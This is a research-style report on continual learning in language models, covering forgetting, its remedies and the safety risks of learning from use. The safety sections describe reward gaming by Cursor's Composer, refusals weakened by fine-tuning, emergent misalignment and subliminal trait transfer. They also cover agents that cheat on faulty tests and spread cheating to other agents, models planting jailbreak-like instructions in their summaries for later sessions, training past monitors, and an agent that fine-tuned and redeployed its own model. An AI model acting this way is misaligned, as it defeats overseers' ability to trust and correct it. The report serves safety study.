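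Suppose a weight was 0 after task A, and task B alone, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, would move it to 1. With $\lambda=1$, the total loss is lowest at $\theta=1/(1+F)$, where $F$ is the weight's importance. A weight with an importance of 0.01 moves to 0.99, while one with an importance of 9 moves only to 0.1.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten Atari games, counting human-level play or better as 1 point per game. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the network forgot how to play each game as it trained on others. With the penalty, it learned to play several games. In a simpler test with images of digits, a penalty of equal strength on every weight protected the old task but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one.

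Language model developers seldom use this kind of penalty on its own. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the computing resources needed to estimate the importance of billions of weights, and partly to doubts about whether the same weights stay important from task to task.

### Separate weights for new knowledge

A developer can also freeze the old weights and train a new adapter for each task. The base model then forgets nothing, but the adapters accumulate, the software must choose the right one for each request, and training on one task can't improve performance on another. If a single adapter keeps learning, later training can overwrite what it learned earlier, and while it is switched on it also affects performance on the old tasks.

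*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines adapters with replay to preserve learned preferences. It trains on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The training loss includes a factor $(1-\sigma(r))^2$, where $\sigma(r)$ rises towards 1 as the model comes to favour the preferred response more strongly than it did at first. At $\sigma(r)=0.9$ the factor is 0.01, so pairs the model has already learned have little further effect on the weights. After each task, the method also shrinks any part of the adapter's update that points along the directions of earlier updates. Li and colleagues treat that part as a conflict with past learning, but an update that agreed with an earlier one would also point along those directions. They report better retention than existing methods on a sequence of six preference tasks.

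*Sparse memory layers* separate knowledge much more finely. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced one MLP layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million slots. Each token uses only the few slots whose keys match it best, so in principle the model can store a new fact in slots that little else depends on.

Updating every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot a score:

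$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the current batch of training text uses slot $i$, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, however often the current batch uses it. A slot that accounts for 2% of the current batch's use and appears in only nine of the 1,000 batches scores about 0.09. In the main test, the software updated the 500 highest-scoring slots and kept everything else fixed.

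The model had to learn 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Afterwards, its score on a separate set of factual questions had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with sparse updates, which taught it the new facts at least as well. Some of this advantage came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, because Lin and colleagues used whichever one worked best for each method. When all three methods used the same optimiser, sparse updates still caused the least forgetting, but by a smaller margin.

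In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three layers of an existing half-billion-parameter model with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they had to repair it by training it on general conversations. The repaired model then learned new facts quickly with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning made the model worse at maths. The best rule for choosing memory slots varied between datasets, and it's unclear how well the method would work on a much larger model.

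### Training on the model's own outputs

Ordinary fine-tuning uses answers that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own. Researchers call data *on-policy* if it comes from the model as it currently is. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that on-policy training causes much less forgetting, and that they could predict the amount from the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the new one $\pi$:

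$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The average is over prompts $x$ from the *new* task, and the sum is over possible answers $y$. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. A developer can measure the divergence during training because it requires no old data.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many versions with different settings, some by fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. When versions scored equally on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept their old abilities almost intact, while fine-tuning had damaged them, most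 of all after training on maths.

To test many possible predictors, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller network that had learned to recognise items of clothing and classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. They trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved and 52–55% for changes in activations. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

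A small example suggests why it matters where the training answers come from. Suppose the original model gives one correct bug fix a probability of 60%, another correct fix 10%, and a wrong one 30%. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong fix and keeps the two correct ones in proportion, their probabilities become 86% and 14%. If every demonstration uses the rarer correct fix, fine-tuning moves its probability towards 100%. Both models are now always right, but the fine-tuned one is much further from the original. Measured as $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the distance is $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.3$ for fine-tuning and $\ln(1/0.7)\approx0.36$ for reinforcement learning.

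Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the smallest such distance. The proof concerns the divergence with $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the small network, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. They also found that the benefit is not specific to reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned the small network on labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

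Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also reduced forgetting substantially with a method that takes less compute: fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with new answers generated at the start of each pass through the data. Using answers generated only once, before training, didn't help enough.

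The link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold, however. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models learning new facts. On one dataset, a larger divergence went with more forgetting, but on a biomedical dataset it often went with less. Neither result is very firm, because there were only six trained models for each combination of model and dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a shift on the new task would disrupt old ones.

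Still, their results bear on how to define a bounded update. A limit on how far the weights may move looks like a poor safeguard, since the small network sometimes forgot a lot after small changes and little after large ones. A limit on changes in the outputs seems better, although a small change on new-task prompts doesn't guarantee a small change elsewhere. (Limits on forgetting that can be proved come in a later section.)

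### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. The student sees only a question, while the teacher also sees a demonstration. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The assistant could learn about `load_ledger` this way without having to imitate how one engineer writes everything else.

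This works only if the demonstration makes the teacher better. On a set of tool-use problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% without a demonstration and 100% with one. The demonstration also changed the model's outputs less than ordinary fine-tuning did, with about half the KL divergence from the original model.

In a test with articles about natural disasters of 2025, a model trained with the method answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for one fine-tuned on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. A model trained directly on the articles answered only 9% of questions fully correctly, so a model can learn to predict a text well without being able to use what it contains.

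The model also learned three skills in sequence while keeping the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill decayed once training on the next began. The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It also did worse than fine-tuning when tested on a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the demonstrations in its prompt. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text.

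SDPO, the method behind the table at the start of this section, is similar, but its teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. The paper that introduced it, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), reports that, relative to what it gained on a coding task, SDPO damaged other abilities less than GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result over their four tasks. GRPO learned more slowly, reaching 44.7% on maths where SDPO reached 56.4%, but after all four tasks the GRPO-trained model was better than the original model in every category they tested.

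One likely reason for the difference is that SDPO gives feedback on every token, so it reinforces accidental features of an answer along with useful ones. The teacher can make this worse. In one version, the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, so the student's quirks passed into the teacher and back to the student. That model's scores fell to nearly zero after the third task. When the model trained on maths alone, updating the teacher only periodically raised the maths score from 34.4% to 55.0%.

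Wang and colleagues also found that SDPO did the most damage to tasks moderately similar to the new one. Training on maths, for example, lowered the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 62.9% to 58.7%, while scores on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. Someone checking an update for forgetting should therefore look closely at moderately similar tasks, as well as testing the new task and a few unrelated ones.

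These are some of the best measurements of repeated learning so far, but the conditions are much more controlled than those of a job. The researchers chose the tasks, presented them one after another and had a correct answer for each question. An assistant at work would get a mix of tasks, and much of its feedback would be ambiguous or late.

### Systems built to keep learning

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training material. In the inner loop, the model reads a new passage and writes a *self-edit*, typically a list of statements that follow from the passage, and SEAL fine-tunes an adapter on it. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and SEAL rewards the self-edits that led to the best answers. Over repeated rounds, the model writes self-edits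 that are easier to learn from.

After this training, the updated model answered 47.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. SEAL's material also worked better than material from GPT-4.1. On a small set of ARC puzzles chosen to be solvable with test-time training, the model selected its own practice problems and training settings. Its selections led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the outer loop.

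The reward depends only on the current passage or puzzle, so the outer loop doesn't discourage self-edits that damage other knowledge. However, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that while a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, in SEAL it can only supply training data and settings to a fixed update procedure. A developer could inspect the data before the update, although it might not be obvious what the model would learn from it.

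Test-time training divides a model into fast weights and slow weights. *Nested Learning* proposes more than two speeds, using a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another only after many thousands, so a passing detail affects the first block, while a lasting pattern has time to reach the second. *Nested Learning* reports that Hope, a model with this kind of memory, performs better at continual learning and on long inputs. A single bad session should affect the slower blocks less, but anything that keeps recurring can still change them.

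### Cursor's live training

Cursor's models learn from real use on a large scale. Tab, its autocomplete model, handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on programmers' reactions produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, in relative terms. These changes almost cancel out ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so for the same number of requests, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing about a fifth fewer.

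Composer, the larger coding model, goes through a similar cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from programmers' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts their reactions into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the data stays on-policy, or nearly so. The gradient calculation assumes that the rewarded actions came from the model being trained, so old data makes the updates less reliable. The short cycle should also limit forgetting if the results above carry over.

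Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains on measures that matter to programmers, but they don't show whether the model lost abilities that people seldom used.

Composer also learned to game the reward. It often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Cursor responded by counting invalid calls as failures.

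Another problem came from the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it, and the share of responses with an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

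Jackson and colleagues argue that models are more likely to game the reward in live training than in simulations, but also less likely to get away with it, because real users complain when the work isn't done. That is plausible for failures that users notice, but programmers usually react within an hour of an edit, so code with a flaw discovered a month later would have earned the same reward as sound code.

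Longer tasks will make feedback less frequent. They also make it harder to work out which step deserved the reward, because a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's account of the later Composer 2.5. That model's training includes written feedback to help with this. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If each organisation had its own sequence of checkpoints, a habit learned at one company would no longer spread to the others, but testers would have many more models to check.

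## What happens to safe behaviour when a model learns from use?

Later training can weaken a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, just as training on other tasks ruined a model's tool use in the last section. This kind of forgetting is harder to notice, because programmers will complain if their assistant forgets `load_ledger`, but few would find out that it had become more willing to write malware.

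### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it comply with more harmful requests, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave each model a few hundred harmful requests. Training on Alpaca, one of these collections, raised the share of requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with from about 5% to about 30%, and the share for Llama 2 from less than 1% to about 16%.

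One likely reason is that these collections contain hardly any refusals. Almost every example is a request followed by an answer, so each gradient step makes the model slightly more likely to answer the next request, whatever it is.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports something similar in GPT-4o, which became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of fine-tuning on harmless human data. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and training on harmless data made that behaviour worse.

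Test-time training can weaken refusals too. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) let models adapt to the prompt alone. The share of harmful requests that a model answered at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average, although the largest models stayed near their starting level. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that harmful compliance was on average 13 percentage points higher when updates lasted for a whole chat than when models received the same user messages without updates.

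### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on bad examples in one narrow area can make a model behave badly in many others. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They discovered it by accident when a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

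*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on risky financial data, Llama-3.3-70B gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time, up from zero. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A coding assistant that learns from a codebase full of careless shortcuts would get a mild version of this training, though it's unclear whether ordinary carelessness is bad enough to have the same effect.

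Li and colleagues argue that the spread is predictable. They fine-tuned six open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, in twelve combinations. They also ran the original models on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and recorded the activations. They defined the distance of a test prompt $x$ from the training data as

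$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(a(x),\mu\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the vector of activations for the prompt and $\mu$ is the average vector for the training prompts. The distance is zero if the two vectors point the same way.

After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data generally got the worst answers. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and an AI judge's score for how evil the answer was averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil with distance. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07. These figures somewhat overstate how well distance predicts the harm, because they come from the best layer of each network and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. A developer could still measure the distance before an update to see which kinds of request the new data was most likely to affect.

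Li and colleagues found that the same training content caused much more misalignment when it was written as advice than when it was written as code. For example, models fine-tuned on bad medical advice misbehaved less often when the advice was rewritten as code, although it was just as bad.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with the result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, unless differences in the training data explain it. The paper also found that models usually master the narrow task before they become misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. A developer can stop a single training run early, but a system that learns every day has no obvious stopping point.

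*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, and shows that two fine-tuned models can have the same overall rate of bad answers while misbehaving in different ways. An update could therefore make a model's behaviour worse without changing that rate.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models,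 and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

A short calculation suggests how this is possible. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to its weights. On any input, that changes the teacher's output by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on the output. The student trains to match the teacher's output, with half the squared difference as its loss. Its first gradient step is then $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

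$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the input was about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. Their result doesn't guarantee that the student will show the trait, and it doesn't directly cover a teacher that got the trait from an instruction. It also requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, as copies of one assistant that learn from each other's work would.

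*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to adapter training. This explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company gives no details of how its fine-tuning service works. If it is right, developers could avoid the problem by training all the weights, but many of the learning systems described so far use adapters.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

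In those experiments, researchers chose the training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents that learn from their own experience by changing their weights, memory, tools or *workflow* (the series of steps in which they use the model).

The Absolute Zero system updates its weights by setting itself coding problems and training on its attempts to solve them. Every version that Shao and colleagues tested gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after this training than before it. When they repeated the training and tested the model every ten steps, the number of safe answers declined gradually over 200 steps, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. They also tested an agent that operates a computer. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites at first, but after training itself it followed such instructions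 and clicked on phishing links.

The memory experiment used a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a collection of real software bugs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Without these notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the notes in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and its rate of successful harmful output rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. The model's weights did not change. It isn't clear whether the strategies themselves caused the drop in refusals, or whether any long text about getting code to work would have had a similar effect.

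Agents can also draw the wrong lesson from good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback they had earned. In one, an agent that had previously succeeded by reassuring users told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the models acted against the interests of the user or the company without a history, but they did so in 71.8% of cases on average when given one. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so this figure doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice. But they also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own history. Its behaviour was stable until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to give refunds too freely.

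Another system searched automatically for a better workflow for coding tasks. It found a harmless-looking one that generates three answers and combines them. The last step tended to select the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one if the request was harmful.

Shao and colleagues tried simple instructions as a remedy. They told the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, and told the workflow to pay attention to safety when it combined answers.

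| What the agent changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on coding strategies | Refused requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Record of actions and ratings | Acted against the user's or company's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refused requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

For models whose weights changed, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75% in the one reported case. All of these remedies helped, but none restored safety to its original level.

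The results for tools are less informative because there is no comparison with the same agents before they learned. When agents made a tool for one task and then reused it for a riskier one, an average of 65.5% of the runs were unsafe, but this may only show that models often write insecure code.

### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an ordinary update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that went wrong in a similar way. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*: it flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

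OpenAI described the causes the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the update.

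People at OpenAI chose the changes and decided when to release them, so this wasn't continual learning in the strict sense. But it shows that a reward from real users can damage a model's behaviour while its scores on the usual tests improve. The trial could not easily have caught the problem, because it measured what users liked, and many people like flattery. A system that updated itself every night from the same ratings could have the same problem, with fewer people looking at each version.

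### Could a model's goals change?

A change in a model's goals would be more serious than a change in a habit, such as refusing harmful requests, because it could affect every task. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a model's goals might change.

First, developers lose control over how a model generalises. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, most of the training data comes from whatever job the model is doing, and the updates favour whatever scores well in that job. The essay compares this to how people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and how salespeople often get better at manipulation. Long jobs might make the problem worse, since a model that works towards one result for weeks may come to give more weight to the result and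 less to how it gets there. Developers also lose some control over the model's knowledge, because even if they leave dangerous material out of the training data, the model might pick it up later.

The experiments above support part of this argument, since they show that training on one thing can affect behaviour elsewhere. But the loss of control is a matter of degree. Cursor, for example, designs the reward for its coding model and tests each checkpoint before release. Many tasks also reward honest work. For instance, if an assistant is right about a bug, the code runs regardless of what else the assistant has learned.

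The second possibility is *value systematisation*, Richard Ngo's term for the process in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. The usual human example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring only about maximising welfare.

An agent's goals might change when it reflects on them. To do a long task well, it has to ask whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, and it might then ask the same about its main goals. Conflicts between instructions could prompt this. Suppose a software team wants its assistant to follow the team's conventions and also to keep all tests passing. When it can't do both, it decides that passing tests matters more and saves this as a general rule in its notes. In a frozen model, the conclusion would disappear at the end of the session, but the saved rule affects every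 later session that loads the note.

There are several reasons to doubt this argument. An agent can question its methods without questioning its purpose, and developers may train it not to question its purpose. The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about what would trigger systematisation, and its examples come from human philosophy. People who adopt a sweeping moral theory often go on living much as before. Reflection can also improve values. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. The argument does show that persistent memory gives each act of reflection more influence, but it is the most speculative of the three.

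Third, tendencies could spread between copies of a model through shared memory or shared weights. In an early example from the essay, some chatbot personas encouraged users to post prompts that would bring out the same persona in other chats. With shared memory, this could happen without people's help. Alex Mallen, another researcher, argues that the values that spread would tend to be dangerous ones, because an AI system that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later copies, while a system that doesn't want it has no particular reason to do so.

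Some evidence suggests that models can write to their successors in this way. When a long task outgrows the context window, the software has the model write a summary and continue from that. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that some models had put unauthorised instructions into these summaries during training. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, which resembled jailbreaks, in one training run for an unreleased model, and at least one of the instructions affected later behaviour. However, a model that passes on an instruction has not necessarily passed on a goal, and the instruction lasts only as long as the text that contains it.

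### Does cheating spread between agents?

The most direct test of the third argument is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report that the test was faulty, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

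Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file with its teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

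Bad behaviour can spread through a shared record, but it's less clear that it lasts. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

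Vaid suggests that agents took the record as permission to cheat and learned from it a method that worked. There is evidence for both explanations, and the results don't look much like agents acquiring a goal. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also included the auditors' later reversal of the acceptance, so permission matters, but copying remained common. Even without a teammate's cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence about how acceptance worked.

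The cheater's attempts to persuade other agents had no effect, which is some evidence against Mallen's concern. When it recommended its approach in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 when it said nothing. An honest agent's warning reduced the number to 18. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

All the agents had fixed weights, so Vaid tested only learning in context and through notes. A system that trained on these teams' accepted solutions would learn almost entirely from cheats, because honest code could not pass. Vaid notes that whether this would cause lasting misalignment is an open question.

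### Learners that shape their own training data

When a model learns from use, its behaviour affects the data it learns from next. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for this in 2020. A main example is content recommendation, where a system that recommends videos changes what its viewers want to watch, then trains on their new tastes.

In ordinary training the data comes from a fixed source. In use, the source depends on the current weights, and an update becomes

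$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta;x)\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t}$$

Here $D(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of data that the system meets when its weights are $\theta_t$.

Suppose that 10 of a shop's 100 weekly customers ask for refunds they aren't owed, and its customer-service agent grants them. If everyone who gets one returns the next week with a friend who also wants one, while the other 90 customers stay the same, the share of undeserved requests rises from 10% to 18%, 31% and then 47%. By the fourth week, nearly half the ratings the agent learns from are thanks for undeserved refunds, even though nobody has changed the reward.

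Missing data can be just as misleading. Suppose Cursor's autocomplete model, which should stay quiet below a 25% chance of acceptance, estimates a 20% chance for a type of suggestion when the true chance is 40%. It doesn't make those suggestions and gets no feedback on them, so training can't correct the estimate unless the software occasionally shows them anyway. Cursor's larger model, Composer, exploited a similar gap when it made invalid tool calls that kept its failures out of the training data.

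All of this can happen without the model planning to change its users. The gradient step treats $D(\theta_t)$ as given, so it doesn't reward the model for shifting the data. Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop can select for changing the users if it compares several learners over a longer period and keeps the most successful, because a learner whose users became easier to please will do well in that comparison. A company runs an outer loop like this when it keeps whichever version of its assistant had the best ratings last month. Krueger and colleagues also found that regularly swapping the learners between groups of users reduced the effect, because each learner then lost the benefit of the changes it had caused.

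Safety measures can become part of the data a model learns from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that if an agent sees how a monitor scores its actions and learns from the scores, it is in effect training to get past the monitor.

An agent with enough access can go further and train the model itself. The security company Irregular reported such a case in September 2026 in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. One open model acted as a coding agent and also powered an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. It got every query in the initial test wrong.

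Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to the model's weights and training tools, and could deploy a new version. It concluded that the model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it on kelp and replaced the old version. Because the same model ran both the application and the agent, the agent had also changed the model that would run future copies of itself.

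This was a reasonable way to do what Irregular had asked, and it doesn't suggest that the agent was trying to preserve or improve itself. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models often thought of fine-tuning without any hint, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

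In further tests, Irregular showed that this kind of update could remove a learned refusal, and that the new model could learn sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. Both changes affected every service that used the model. The lost refusal is the clearest link to the earlier experiments. An agent that fine-tunes a model to fix a bug will probably check that the bug is gone, but it has no particular reason to check whether the model still refuses requests it used to refuse.

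### What limits the damage?

The simplest protection is to discard what the model has learned. In test-time training, resetting the model after each input stops damage from building up, although the model may still answer that input unsafely. Deleting a misleading history from memory should also work, because the models that acted badly with one behaved well without it. To undo weight updates, the developer needs an earlier checkpoint. Each of these resets also removes anything useful the model has learned.

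Larger models aren't consistently safer. They resisted best when trained only on the prompt, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that emergent misalignment gets more severe as models get larger (a correlation of 0.67). The coding agent that lost nearly half its refusals was based on a 480-billion-parameter model. Gentler training seems more dependable than size. For models that developers can fine-tune only through a company's service, smaller gradient steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the new task.

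*Character training*, which aims to give a model stable values and habits, might make safe behaviour harder to undo. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic about this and suggests that a developer could repeat a little character training every day before releasing the updated model. Indirect evidence suggests that models differ in how firmly they hold to rules. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. But another study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Neither study tested whether good habits survive changes to the weights.

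Learning after release could also make faults quicker to fix. At present, a developer that finds a problem often adds a line to the model's standing instructions. A model that keeps learning could instead train on the correct behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that after training on insecure code had made a model broadly misaligned, training it on a small number of correct examples suppressed the misalignment, even if the examples came from a different subject.

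The extra safety training in the study by Shao and colleagues recovered much less. The effect of a few thousand bad examples may be easier to reverse than a gradual loss of refusals, but the models and methods were too different to be sure. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also warns that its result applies only to this type of misalignment.

A persistent memory might also help people understand what an agent has done. Agents often lose their earlier reasoning when their context window fills up or the software removes it, and can then explain their actions only partially. An honest agent with a detailed record of its past could explain them better.

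## Do interpretability tools still work after the weights change?

An agent's account of its behaviour may be incomplete or dishonest, so researchers also look for evidence in its activations. The tools for this have their own parameters, which researchers fit to a particular checkpoint. After an update, the same activations can mean something different, and the tool may give wrong results without warning.

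### How researchers fit the tools

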